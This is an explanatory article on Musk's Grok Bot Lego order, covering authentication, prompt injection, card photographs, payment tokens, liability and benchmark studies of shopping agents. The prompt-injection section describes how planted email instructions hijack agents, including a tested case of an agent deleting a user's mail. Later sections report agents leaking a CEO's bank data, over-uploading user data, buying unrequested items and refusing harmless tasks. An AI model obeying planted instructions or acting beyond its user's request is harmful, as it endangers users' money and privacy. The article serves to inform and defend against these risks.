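An order number identifies an order but doesn't show that the person quoting it is the customer. Security specialists call that second check authentication, as distinct from identification, and a support desk that accepts an order number as authentication could let a stranger change the order.

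A cloakroom ticket both identifies a coat and entitles the holder to collect it, which works as long as the owner keeps the ticket in a pocket. An order number is harder to keep private because it appears in emails and on paperwork, and the shop's staff need to see it to do their work. Musk's was never much of a secret, even before he showed it to his followers.

The order number isn't essential for finding an order either. Lego tells customers who never received a number that it can still check whether their order arrived, presumably by searching for other details, such as a name or email address. This helps customers who forget their number, and it is safe as long as finding the order doesn't by itself let the caller change it.

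Sophia's part in the chat may have been safe for the same reason. A chatbot can safely take a cancellation request from anyone if someone checks the customer's identity before acting on it. The screenshots show that a stranger could reach the queue, but not whether Lego's team would have made that check, so they don't establish that Lego's security was weak.

SpaceXSI divided the work similarly when it first put Grok Bot on its own customer support. The agent could propose what to do about a ticket, but SpaceXSI (2026) limited it to internal notes and required "human approval for every write action", meaning any step that would change something. This protects customers from an agent's mistakes, but it protects them from impostors only if the person approving the change asks for proof. Human involvement didn't stop the hackers who got into Mat Honan's account in 2012, because Apple employees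 let them in.

How much proof a shop should ask for depends on what the caller wants. Someone who learns that a parcel is in the warehouse can do very little with that. A false cancellation is annoying, but the customer normally gets the money back and can order again. A false change of address is worse because it can send the goods to a thief. A shop shouldn't demand a passport from everyone who asks where their Lego is, but it should require more than an order number before redirecting a parcel.

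In Musk's case, further questions about the order would hardly have helped, because a stranger could have read the billing address, the total and the last digits of the card off the same image. Lego needed a check that didn't rely on details in the image. For example, a shop can send a message to the e-mail address on the order and wait for the customer to confirm, since seeing the address doesn't give a stranger access to the mailbox.

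But here the mailbox belonged to an AI agent. If a shop asks such an agent to confirm a change, the agent has to work out whether its user requested it. If the agent confirms every request it receives, the confirmation step offers no protection.

### The prank mail

Grok Bot was ignoring the prank e-mails and the Lego account opened with its address. In 瓦砾村夫's translation, the bot told Musk that it would not reply to anyone. Neither the column nor Musk's other quoted replies give the number of e-mails or their contents.

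The Lego account probably gave its creator no control over the order. Lego lists an order in a customer's account if the customer was logged in when placing it, and Grok Bot had probably checked out as a guest. But if Grok Bot later tried to create its own Lego account, its email address would already be taken, and it would have to recover the existing account through its mailbox.

Refusing to answer was sensible, because a prankster who gets a reply learns that someone is reading and may also learn something useful. But Grok Bot could not ignore its mail. It was still making daily checks and had promised to forward the tracking number, which Lego sends by e-mail. To find the real message among the fakes, an agent has to read at least the senders and subject lines, and probably some of the text.

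Lego says customers can also find the tracking number by checking the order status on its website. Grok Bot had used the order page to check on the cancellation, and it could get the tracking number there too. That is safer than relying on e-mail, because anyone can send a message that claims to come from Lego, but they would have to break into Lego's systems to change the page.

### Prompt injection

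Prank mail is mostly a nuisance to a person, who can delete it. For an AI agent, it also carries the danger of prompt injection, in which a stranger plants instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent will follow them.

The weakness exists because the user's instructions and the text of any e-mail or web page the agent opens go into the same language model. Developers train models to treat the user's words as instructions and the rest as information, but this training sometimes fails. The agent may then act on a sentence in an e-mail as if its user had written it.

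The possible damage depends on what the agent can do. A chatbot with no tools might give a strange answer, while an agent with a browser, saved logins and a means of payment might send private information to a stranger or buy something its user never wanted. Grok Bot's shared logins increase the possible damage, because a Bot used only to read mail could reach accounts the user opened for another Bot's work.

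In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), Anthropic tested an agent that works in a web browser, using 123 test cases that covered 29 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new protections and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, before the protections were added, a malicious e-mail claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted the user's e-mails without asking. Three months later, in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (2025), Anthropic reported a success rate of about 1% for a newer model with better safeguards, but still considered the risk meaningful. The two tests used different attacks, so comparing their results doesn't show exactly how much protection improved.

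A public contest the same year produced a far larger sample. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in thirty. Most of the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

All these tests predate Grok Bot, and agents have improved since, so the percentages are not its odds of being fooled in October 2026. The contest is still relevant to Musk's post because the number of attempts matters. An email address that only a few shops know receives a few messages, nearly all from companies that want to deliver something. Once the address is public, strangers can easily try as often as they like, and even an agent that resists 99 attempts in 100 will eventually be fooled if enough people keep trying.

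Grok Bot's silence also helps here, because an attacker who gets no reply has to guess how to adjust the next attempt. It is only a partial defence, because an agent that has been deceived may follow an e-mail's instructions without replying.

Nobody has reported that any message to Grok Bot worked, or even that any contained a prompt injection. Most of the senders were probably joking. But Grok Bot's statement that it was ignoring the messages is weak evidence that none succeeded, since an agent may follow a planted instruction without detecting that it has done so. Musk would learn more from a list of what the agent did after the mail began to arrive, including the websites it opened and any purchases it attempted.

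The usual precautions are meant to work even if the agent misses a trick. Its developer can have a separate program discard mail from unknown senders before the model reads it, deny the Bot that reads mail access to saved logins, and require the user to approve each purchase on a screen the agent can't operate. For this order, Musk could also have closed the mailbox and let Grok Bot track the parcel on Lego's website.

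## Whether a shopper should give an agent a photograph of a card

A stranger could do little with the last four digits in Musk's screenshot. The afternoon before, though, in an October 10 post that Landymore quotes, Musk had told users to "take a picture of your credit card, drop it in the chat", and said Grok Bot would then find the best deal and order the item. This works, but it leaves a readable copy of the card in a chat log, and Grok Bot has safer ways to pay at the same shops.

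### How Musk paid for the Lego

Musk may not have followed his own advice. Landymore writes that he used Grok to "do exactly that", and PCWPlus claims that he photographed both sides of the card, but neither gives a source.

The Hungarian detail is a little odd, because most American Express cards have the number and the security code on the front, so one photograph would have been enough. The card brand also makes it less likely that Musk used one of the single-use Stripe Link cards that Grok Bot can pay with, since those normally run on the Visa or Mastercard network. He had recommended photographs only hours before, so a natural guess is that he sent one, but he could also have typed the card in himself or used one he had saved earlier.

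### The privacy policy and the Community Note

X users reportedly answered the October 10 post with a Community Note, a correction that appears beneath a post. They pointed out that xAI warns people against putting personal information in prompts.

xAI does ask for this. ConductAtlas' *User advised not to input personal information*, a record from a service that monitors companies' terms, quotes the privacy policy of May 2026. In it, xAI asks users to "NOT include personal information in your prompts and inputs into our Service". A photograph of a card, with the holder's name on it, is personal information on any ordinary reading.

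But ConductAtlas found similar clauses on 282 of the 352 platforms it compared, so the request is close to boilerplate. A user who followed it literally also could never buy anything with Grok Bot, which needs a name and an address to order a parcel. The note showed that Musk had contradicted his company's lawyers, but it didn't identify a particular danger.

The rules on storage matter more. According to גינזבורג, the policy lets xAI keep what users upload, including images, and use it to improve the service and train models. If a user deletes a conversation, xAI promises to delete the data within 30 days, unless it needs the data for "legal, compliance, or safety purposes", as quoted by ConductAtlas. The 30-day limit doesn't apply to a card photograph if the user forgets about it and never deletes the conversation.

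xAI revised the policy that same weekend. ConductAtlas' *User content used for model training* (2026) lists a version dated October 11, the day of the Lego post, but had not checked the clause on improving the service against it. The terms of service got a new date a day later, when the company replaced the name xAI with SpaceXSI, ConductAtlas notes. The change of name probably explains the timing of both.

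Much of this may not apply to Grok Bot, however. Users sign in to it through Cursor, and their Cursor account settings determine whether their data is used for training. In *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise*, Cursor promises not to train on customer data when a setting called Privacy Mode is on, or when it can't verify whether the setting is on. A Grok Bot user with Privacy Mode on is therefore better protected against training than the chatbot's policy suggests.

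Under Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms*, the agent may keep files, credentials and memory in its cloud environment, and deleting a Bot may not delete them. Grok on X is covered by X's own terms. Musk only told people to use "the chat", so a follower might reasonably have wondered which chat he meant.

### Where the card number goes

When a shopper sends an agent a photograph of a card, the number passes through several places:

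1. The phone saves the photograph and, on many phones, copies it to the owner's online photo library.
2. The app uploads the image, which becomes part of the stored conversation.
3. The AI model reads the digits. They are now among the material it works from, along with any web pages and e-mails it opens, so a successful prompt injection could get the agent to pass them on.
4. The agent opens the shop's checkout page on its cloud computer and types in the number, expiry date and security code. If it takes a screenshot to check its work, that may show them too.
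5. The shop sends the details to its payment processor, and the card issuer approves or declines the charge.

A shopper who types a card into a shop's website gives the details to the shop. Sending an agent a photograph of the card also leaves copies on the phone and in the conversation, and these remain after the parcel has arrived.

A photograph of a card can keep the number, expiry date, security code and holder's name together for as long as the conversation exists. The card industry forbids shops to store that code after a payment goes through, so that a thief who breaks into a shop's database gets card numbers without codes.

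The official instructions for Grok Bot now advise against what Musk recommended. An older copy of xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* told users not to send passwords or one-time codes in ordinary chat, but didn't mention card numbers. The November 23 version has a section headed "Keep passwords and payment details out of the chat". Because the older copy is undated, there is no way to tell whether the Lego episode had anything to do with the change.

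The newer page describes several alternatives. The user can type the card details into a Secure Form, and the software fills in the checkout page without showing the number to the model. The user can also take control of the cloud computer, enter the card details and hand control back. Either way, the shop gets the same card number as it would from a photograph, and the order takes the shopper perhaps a minute longer.

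A third option is to save the card in Vault, Grok Bot's store for logins and cards. Cursor tells business customers that a Bot fills in cards from Vault without seeing them, but xAI says that, in the Grok Bot app, a Bot can see a saved card's number and security code. xAI's statement is more specific, so a cautious user should assume that the Bot can see the card. The Bot can also pay with a saved card without asking for approval each time. xAI advises anyone who wants to approve every payment not to save the card.

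### Payment tokens and Stripe Link

A payment token stands in for a card number and can be limited to one shop, one amount or one use. The agent can pay with the token but never has the real card number, so it can't leak that number.

The payments company Stripe confirms that Grok Bot can already pay this way through Link. In *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Hill explains how the agent version of Link works. The shopper first connects the agent to a Link account. When the agent finds something to buy, it sends Link a spend request that describes the purchase. The shopper gets a notification and approves or refuses the request. If the shopper approves, Link gives the agent a single-use card number or a Shared Payment Token to pay with.

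At launch, the shopper had to approve every request. Link now also lets people approve a budget and let the agent spend it without further approval. That is more convenient, but an agent with a budget can make several bad purchases before anyone checks them.

The single-use card is the most relevant comparison with Musk's method, because the agent types it into the checkout form like any other card. The shop doesn't need an arrangement with Stripe or even to know that an agent is buying. A Shared Payment Token requires more cooperation from the shop, but Stripe's *Agentic commerce* describes each token as restricted to a specific seller, amount and time window.

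Stripe is one of several companies that have built payment systems for agents since 2025. In April 2025, Visa launched Intelligent Commerce, which gives agents tokens in place of card numbers, and Mastercard introduced Agent Pay (Fortune, 2026). In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for online services in stablecoins, digital money whose value follows an ordinary currency. Stripe released tools for businesses selling through agents that December. In May 2026, Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, launched wallets that let agents hold and spend it within preset rules.

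Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, introduced in September 2025, the shopper signs a digital record of what the agent may buy. If something goes wrong, the bank and the shop can then check what the shopper authorised.

The systems differ in what the shop must support. A stablecoin can't be used at a checkout that only takes cards, and an ordinary toy buyer has little reason to hold one. For an order like Musk's, the realistic choice is between the shopper's own card number and a single-use card or token that stands in for it.

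### What a thief could do with each

If Musk had paid for his $241.34 order with a photographed card, a thief who later got into the conversation would have everything most online shops ask for, except perhaps the billing address, which was on X. If the card had a $10,000 limit and no other charges, the thief could try to spend the remaining $9,758.66 at any shop that didn't ask for a further check. The number would stay useful until the issuer blocked it or the card expired.

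If the agent had a token that worked only at Lego and only up to $250, a thief who stole it before the purchase could buy at most $250 worth of Lego and would have to give Lego a delivery address. After the purchase, a single-use token would be worthless, while a token with a $250 limit on total spending would have $8.66 left.

The token limits theft and overspending, but it might not stop a thief from having the Lego sent somewhere else, because Stripe's list of limits doesn't include the delivery address. It also wouldn't stop the agent from choosing the wrong sets, as long as they came from Lego and cost less than $250, so the shopper still has to check what the agent wants to buy.

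### The case for the photograph

Musk's advice is less reckless than it sounds. Nearly every online shop accepts a card number, and sending a photograph takes seconds. People have long given card numbers to strangers, by reading them over the phone to a restaurant or letting a waiter take the card away. Many have saved the same card at dozens of shops, any of which could be hacked. If somebody steals the number, US law makes the bank bear most of the loss.

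The first argument is the easiest to answer because a single-use card also works at ordinary checkouts. However, the card requires a Link account, and Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet* limits agent payments to customers in the United States and Canada. Shoppers elsewhere can use a Secure Form, which works with the card they already have.

The legal argument is stronger, at least for credit cards. The Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Federal regulators say in their official commentary that the cardholder owes nothing if someone uses only the details printed on the card to order online without authority. This covers the thief in the example above. Musk would have had to report the charges and wait for a new card, but he would probably have lost no money.

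Debit cards are riskier than credit cards because the money leaves the account straight away, and a customer who is slow to report a theft can lose far more than $50. Musk said "credit card", but a follower with only a debit card could easily have missed the distinction.

### When the agent buys the wrong thing

Apart from theft, there is a risk that the agent buys the wrong thing. If Grok Bot had ordered an expensive display model for a small child, the charge might not have counted as unauthorised. The law defines unauthorised use as use by somebody who has no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. Someone who sends an agent a card and tells it to buy Lego has given it authority to do so.

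The difficult part is apparent authority, which exists when the cardholder's own conduct gives the shop good reason to think a buyer has permission, even if the buyer is breaking private instructions. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company had given a pilot a card to buy fuel for certain flights, and he charged about $89,000 in fuel for other flights. A federal appeals court held the company liable because the fuel sellers could not tell the permitted purchases from the rest.

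A shop dealing with an agent is in much the same position. It receives the right card number, security code and billing address, and can't see that the shopper said "under $100" in a chat. A court could distinguish the pilot's case because an AI agent isn't a person. But that might not help the shopper, because a court could treat the agent as the shopper's tool and the purchase as the shopper's own.

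The rules on debit cards, which also weren't written with software in mind, are similar. They don't count a payment as unauthorized if the customer gave the card or other means of access to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that the person no longer had permission.

The hardest case is a purchase that the agent makes because a stranger's e-mail tricked it. The stranger had no authority to use the card, but the agent did, so a bank and its customer could disagree in good faith about whether the purchase was authorized.

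A shopper can also dispute a credit card charge if the goods never arrive or aren't what the shop agreed to deliver. If the agent orders the wrong thing and the shop delivers it, the shopper has to rely on the shop's returns policy instead. That is usually good enough for a sealed box of Lego, but much less help with a non-refundable flight.

Tokens don't remove this problem, and in one respect they make the shopper's position worse, because it is hard to disown a purchase after approving its total on a phone. But they can prevent some mistakes. If the shopper said "under $100", a token with that limit blocks a payment above it, so nobody has to argue afterwards about whether the agent had authority to spend more.

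### The promise to "make you whole"

If neither the bank nor the shop will refund a mistaken purchase, the shopper can only turn to the company behind the agent. An X user described sending Grok Bot a photograph of his card to book a flight on a confusing airline website, according to RedUSERS's *Elon Musk da garantías sobre Grok que SpaceX no considera* (2026). Musk replied on October 15 that if Grok Bot made a mistake with a purchase or leaked a card, "SpaceX will make you whole". He added in brackets that a leak had "never happened yet".

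Musk's promise went further than the similar one he made in August, because it explicitly covered leaked cards and said SpaceX would pay. But he didn't explain how to claim, whether there was a limit, or what counted as a mistake. An agent that books the wrong date has clearly made one, but it is less clear what SpaceX would owe a father if his son found the Lego boring.

RedUSERS reports that SpaceX had been asked about the promise and had not confirmed it. Jornal 24 Horas' *Empresa de Musk promete reembolsar quem tiver compras erradas feitas pelo Grok* (2026) found no mention of such a policy in Grok's terms and no reports of anyone receiving compensation.

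The company has since revised its consumer terms without adding the promise. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated October 27, makes users responsible for the agent's actions and any resulting costs. SpaceXSI disclaims liability for those actions as far as the law allows. It caps any liability at $100 or the amount the user has paid it, whichever is greater, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. After two months at Grok Bot's launch price of $120 a month, a subscriber's cap would be $240, which is $1.34 less than Musk's Lego order.

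The terms exclude "any statements or comments made between you and any of our employees or representatives", which bears directly on a promise made in a reply on X. A user could still argue in court that the chief executive's public promise was binding or was misleading advertising. But the terms send most disputes to courts in two Texas counties and bar class actions where the law permits, so hardly anyone would sue over a Lego order.

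Cursor's terms for Grok Bot, which have no revision date, are even stricter. They make the customer responsible for the agent's actions "whether or not such actions were intended, anticipated, or authorized by Customer", except for harm that the provider directly causes through gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Under these terms, customers should also have a person review financial transactions before allowing them. The terms permit use for "internal business purposes", which doesn't seem to cover buying a child's present. It isn't clear which of the two documents governs a particular shopper, but neither contains Musk's promise.

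RedUSERS notes that Meta and OpenAI, like SpaceX, hold users responsible for what their agents do. SpaceX's chief executive, however, has publicly promised the opposite, which is unusual.

Musk might well keep his word anyway. Refunding a few hundred dollars would cost SpaceX almost nothing, and refusing a customer who complained on X would look bad. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that he made a similarly sweeping promise after the coding tool Grok Build uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of data for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. He announced that the company would delete everything users had uploaded until then. Still, a shopper with a large loss and no audience would be relying on his goodwill.

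Musk's claim that no card had leaked is harder to assess. A week earlier, *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reported that Grok Bot had exposed the bank balances and spending of Shane Mac, a software company's chief executive, to his colleagues. According to RedUSERS, the agent had confused two channels with similar names. Balances aren't card numbers, so Musk's claim could still be true, but the same kind of mistake could leak a card number.

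SpaceX might also not know about a leak. Thieves can wait months before using a stolen number, and a cardholder who has used the same card at fifty shops can't easily tell which one leaked it. This would make it hard to claim on Musk's promise, since the user would have to show that the number came from Grok Bot. A single-use card would make the source much easier to find, because only Link, the agent and the companies handling that payment would have had the number.

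## What one successful purchase shows about shopping agents

How much protection a shopper needs depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. Musk's post describes one successful order. Grok Bot turned a vague request into a paid order on a real shop's website, which is notable because many of the agents researchers had tested over the previous year could not do that reliably. But one success is very little evidence of how the next order will go.

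### What one order can establish

An agent that completes only one order in twenty still has a 5% chance of succeeding on its first order, so one success barely rules out even an agent that bad. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 5% of the time, a tester would need 59 successful orders in a row.

The calculation also assumes that the tester reports every attempt. Musk wrote that he had "just asked" Grok Bot, which suggests a single try, and there is no sign of earlier ones. But he was selling the product and was unlikely to post a failure. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts, and a screenshot of that success looks the same as one from an agent that never fails.

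Completing the checkout is also only part of shopping. Lego gives a recommended age for each set, so anyone with the image could check whether the agent had picked sets for young children, but not whether these five were the most fun. The $241.34 total is harder to judge without knowing what other shops were charging, since they often sell Lego below the list price. Musk had promised followers the day before that Grok Bot would look for the best deal, but his Lego request, as he reported it, didn't mention price.

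### How much Grok Bot did alone

As גינזבורג observed, the screenshot can't show whether the agent placed the order entirely on its own. If Musk checked the basket, the agent saved him some searching and typing, and he could have caught a bad choice before paying for it. If he did nothing, the order is better evidence of the agent's competence, but followers who copied him would be taking a bigger risk.

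SpaceXAI wrote in its launch announcement that Bots "finish jobs end to end", but supported this with praise from early users rather than success rates. One of them, Bennett from sales, had shown Grok Bot a workflow once and now trusted it to run forever "without me verifying and reviewing". He may be right to trust it, but he can't easily know how often it goes wrong if he doesn't review its work.

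### Whose mistake the leak was

Grok Bot showed Musk the order confirmation in a private chat, and Musk published it. Customers need to see the delivery address because they may be the only ones who can spot a mistake in it. In the case a week earlier, the agent itself reportedly sent information to the wrong people, posting a chief executive's bank data where his colleagues could read it.

There is still a good argument that the product should have made Musk's mistake harder to make. People like to share screenshots of things that work, and Musk relies on this to advertise Grok Bot. A chat that puts the addresses, the order number and the agent mailbox next to a success message is likely to lead ordinary users to leak their details, as the company's own chief executive did. The software could show the sets and the total, replace the address with a label such as "home", and reveal the rest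 when the user taps it. Lego's confirmation page already hides all but the last four digits of the card number.

Masking the address, however, makes it harder for the customer to notice a mistake by the agent before the order reaches the warehouse and Lego stops accepting changes. The sensible compromise is to show the full address before payment and mask it afterwards. Another difficulty is that the confirmation was Lego's web page, so the agent would have to find the details in another company's layout. An agent that can fill in an address form should usually manage that, though it might miss something.

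Masking the address by default would therefore have been an improvement, but it only prevents accidental disclosure. Musk maintained that the address was harmless, and a user who believes that can unmask it.

### How agents choose what to buy

Musk's request for "the most fun" sets has no single right answer, so irrelevant details can easily influence the choice. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah and colleagues (2025) measured some of these influences by building a mock online shop, randomising each product's position and labels, and recording about 3,900 choices by each of three models.

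Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about five times as often when the researchers moved it from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row. The best position varied between models, and telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce its effect.

An "Overall Pick" label from the shop also raised the chance that a model would choose a product from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. A "sponsored" label lowered the same 10% chance to 8% or 9%. The models responded sensibly to price and ratings, and an instruction to prioritise price made them more sensitive to it. A shopper who cares about cost should therefore say so, which Musk apparently didn't.

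Sellers can take advantage of these habits. In another experiment, Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. In three-quarters of the cases, sales didn't change significantly. But in some of the remaining cases, the product gained a lot. An iPhone case's share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's purchases, for example, rose by 23.6 percentage points.

People also favour the top of a page and trust a shop's recommendations. The study shows that an agent's choice can depend on page layout as well as the customer's wishes, but without a human comparison group it doesn't show that agents choose worse than their owners would. If Grok Bot chooses in a similar way, the five sets may partly reflect what Lego was promoting that weekend.

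Microsoft researchers tested a market with agents on both sides. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, gave simulated customers agents that searched for a restaurant or a contractor, questioned the businesses' agents and paid. They scored each purchase as

benefit = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the items. For a meal that costs $10 on average, an agent that pays $9 for the right one earns its customer $11. If the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating that the customer asked for, the customer loses the whole $9.

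When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. With 100 results instead of three, the total benefit fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

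The agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received. Bansal and colleagues report that this made answering quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as offering something better. Lego's website doesn't send competing proposals, so an agent with this bias might instead buy the first suitable set without looking at the rest. Musk's screenshot shows only the final basket, so we can't tell from it how many sets the agent considered.

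### How often agents finish the job

Tests on real websites come closer to what Musk did. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live sites, including purchases, bookings and job applications. The agents used the real pages, but the researchers' software intercepted the final request before it reached the site, so no orders were placed. An AI judge then compared each attempt with a human's.

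The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%, though it scored much better on older tests of web agents. Some agents ran into systems that block bots, some refused harmless tasks, and some stopped before the last step. Stopping counted as failure, even if an agent paused at the payment page to ask permission, as many shoppers would want it to.

Shopping agents seem to do better on simpler tasks. *ShopGym* (2026) tested GPT-5 on three real online shops and found that success rates varied widely by type of task.

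| Task | Success rate on real shops |
|---|---|
| Finding an exact product | 100% |
| Finding a substitute | 88.9% |
| Browsing a collection | 80.0% |
| Filtering products | 66.7% |
| Long tasks with several steps | 60.4% |
| Looking up the returns policy | 44.4% |
| Looking up the shipping policy | 11.1% |
| All tasks | 72.7% |

Musk's order was harder than finding a named product because it involved browsing a collection and several further steps. The low scores for shop policies matter because a shopper whose agent buys the wrong thing may have to rely on a returns policy that the agent may not have understood.

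*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) describes a third test, which checked the final baskets of eight agents built on models with downloadable weights. Each agent did 100 shopping tasks, and they got the basket exactly right between 30% and 57% of the time. The weakest agent tended to do too little and run out of turns. The agent that reached its goals most often apparently also bought things nobody had asked for. Musk didn't say in his post how many sets he wanted, so an outsider can't tell whether five was the right number.

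None of these studies tested Grok Bot. The first two experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and *ClawBench* used models from early 2026 or before. The agents on sale in October were probably better, so these percentages shouldn't be read as Grok Bot's failure rate. The kinds of error are more useful because they show what to look for. A confirmation page would reveal hardly any of them, since an agent that picks whatever is at the top of the page or puts too much in the basket still gets a confirmation.

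### When the shop is the obstacle

An agent can also fail because of the shop. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) visited 555 merchants' sites with software that openly identified itself as automated. The software couldn't read the home page of 105 sites (18.9%), including 29% of retail sites and 43% of the 35 travel sites. The researchers also checked 330 online stores and found that only 18 published enough information for an agent to work out the full cost of a purchase.

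Grok Bot may identify itself differently, so shops may block it more or less often than this. But completing an order at Lego doesn't show that it can shop anywhere else, and within days users reported trouble at a much bigger shop.

On October 15, an X user complained that Amazon was blocking his Grok Bot. 凤凰网's *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* (2026) describes his screenshot of a warning that further access by an unauthorised AI agent would violate Amazon's terms of use. He added that the Bot could no longer even open the site. Mullick's *Elon Musk hints at launching Amazon competitor* (2026) calls the restrictions alleged. 凤凰网's *亚马逊封禁AI代理Grok Bot 马斯克快速回应* (2026) likewise attributes reports of the block to users and quotes Amazon only on an earlier dispute with Meta, so the block on Grok Bot is unconfirmed.

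In September, Amazon blocked Meta's new agent, Muse, citing security, privacy and transparency, according to Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026). Amazon also planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

Amazon has had less success in court. It sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop for its user, and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026, which an appeals court overturned in August. According to 凤凰网, the judges reasoned that the user was the one visiting Amazon, with Comet as a tool. Amazon could argue that Grok Bot is different because it runs on a cloud computer supplied by SpaceXSI, not in a browser on the user's own machine. Even if visiting a shop with an agent is legal, the shop may still be able to block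 the agent by technical means.

Musk advised the user to send Grok Bot to other sites, where it could find cheaper products. Before the Lego order, he had reportedly responded to a similar objection by promising that Grok would get around such blocks. His new advice was more realistic, but in giving it he also conceded that an agent can't always buy from the shop its user prefers.

Musk then suggested that someone should perhaps start a competitor to Amazon. According to Sakshi Post's *Musk Hints at Amazon Rival After Grok Shopping Bots Are Blocked* (2026), he was replying to a user who had proposed an "X Shop" where people could buy through AI assistants. 凤凰网 said the remark might simply be a jibe at Amazon. Musk gave no plan or date, so it is best read as a joke, though he may be considering such a business.

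### Growth and cost

Musk kept promoting purchases through Grok Bot after the Lego order, and on October 15 he promised to compensate users for its mistakes. According to *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026), SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told analysts on October 20 that Grok Bot had reached 800,000 paid weekly users earlier that month, twice as many as in September. Musk said it was the fastest product growth he had ever seen and that people were using Grok Bot more each week.

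This growth is better evidence that people find Grok Bot useful than one order by its owner, since few would keep paying for an agent that always failed. But it doesn't show how often the agent succeeds at shopping. Shotwell described businesses as the fastest-growing group, and they use the agent for IT, sales, marketing and engineering. In the remarks Osmonbekov reports, she didn't say how many purchases it had made. The company had put Grok Bot into more of its subscriptions since August, so part of the growth may come from people who got access without seeking it out.

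The growth was expensive, and in late October users began hitting their usage limits much sooner than before. One asked Musk for a reset because his allowance had run out four days early. Musk replied on November 1 that "the cost of serving Grok Bot was unsustainably high relative to revenue". TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were 'unsustainably high'* reports that he had cut the allowances on purpose, and that some users called it a "rug pull".

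*ClawBench* helps explain why agents cost so much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 processed an average of 5.47 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, for each task, which cost $7.51 at its developer's prices. It completed only a third of the tasks, so each success cost about $22.50. GLM-5 completed 24.2% at $0.64 a task, or about $2.60 for each success. Grok Bot's costs may be quite different, but its failed attempts also add to the cost of each success. If a shopper has a weekly allowance, failed attempts use that up too.

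"As easy as that" leaves out what the order cost SpaceXSI. Someone who buys one present a month may never notice a usage limit. But a company that loses money on heavy users has to raise prices, tighten limits or make the agent cheaper to run, and a cheaper model might shop worse. Users would need new tests after such a change, because Allouah and colleagues found that updating a model can greatly change which products it buys.

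### What a better demonstration would disclose

Musk could have made the Lego post much more informative in about a minute by including the whole chat, from request to confirmation, with his personal details covered, and saying how many times he had tried. The chat would probably have shown whether he approved the basket or the payment, and perhaps which sets the agent rejected.

A company that wanted to show that its agent shops well would need to choose the tasks before it knew the results. It could publish, say, 60 shopping requests in advance, covering cheap and expensive goods, vague and exact instructions, and shops that often turn agents away. It would then report every attempt, including:

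- the exact instruction and the version of the agent
- each point at which a person chose, corrected or approved something
- the products and shops the agent compared
- the final basket, the full cost with delivery, and the best price a human shopper could find
- the time and usage allowance spent, failed attempts included.

Most of this wouldn't require buying anything. The testers could stop the final request, as Zhang and colleagues did, and complete only a few orders to check that the right parcel arrives. They could also repeat the Lego request with the sets rearranged on the page. If Grok Bot chose the same five each time, that would be some evidence that it picked them to suit the child and not because of their position on the page. Several young children would be the most useful judges of the result, and the testers could ask them after a week which sets they were still playing with.
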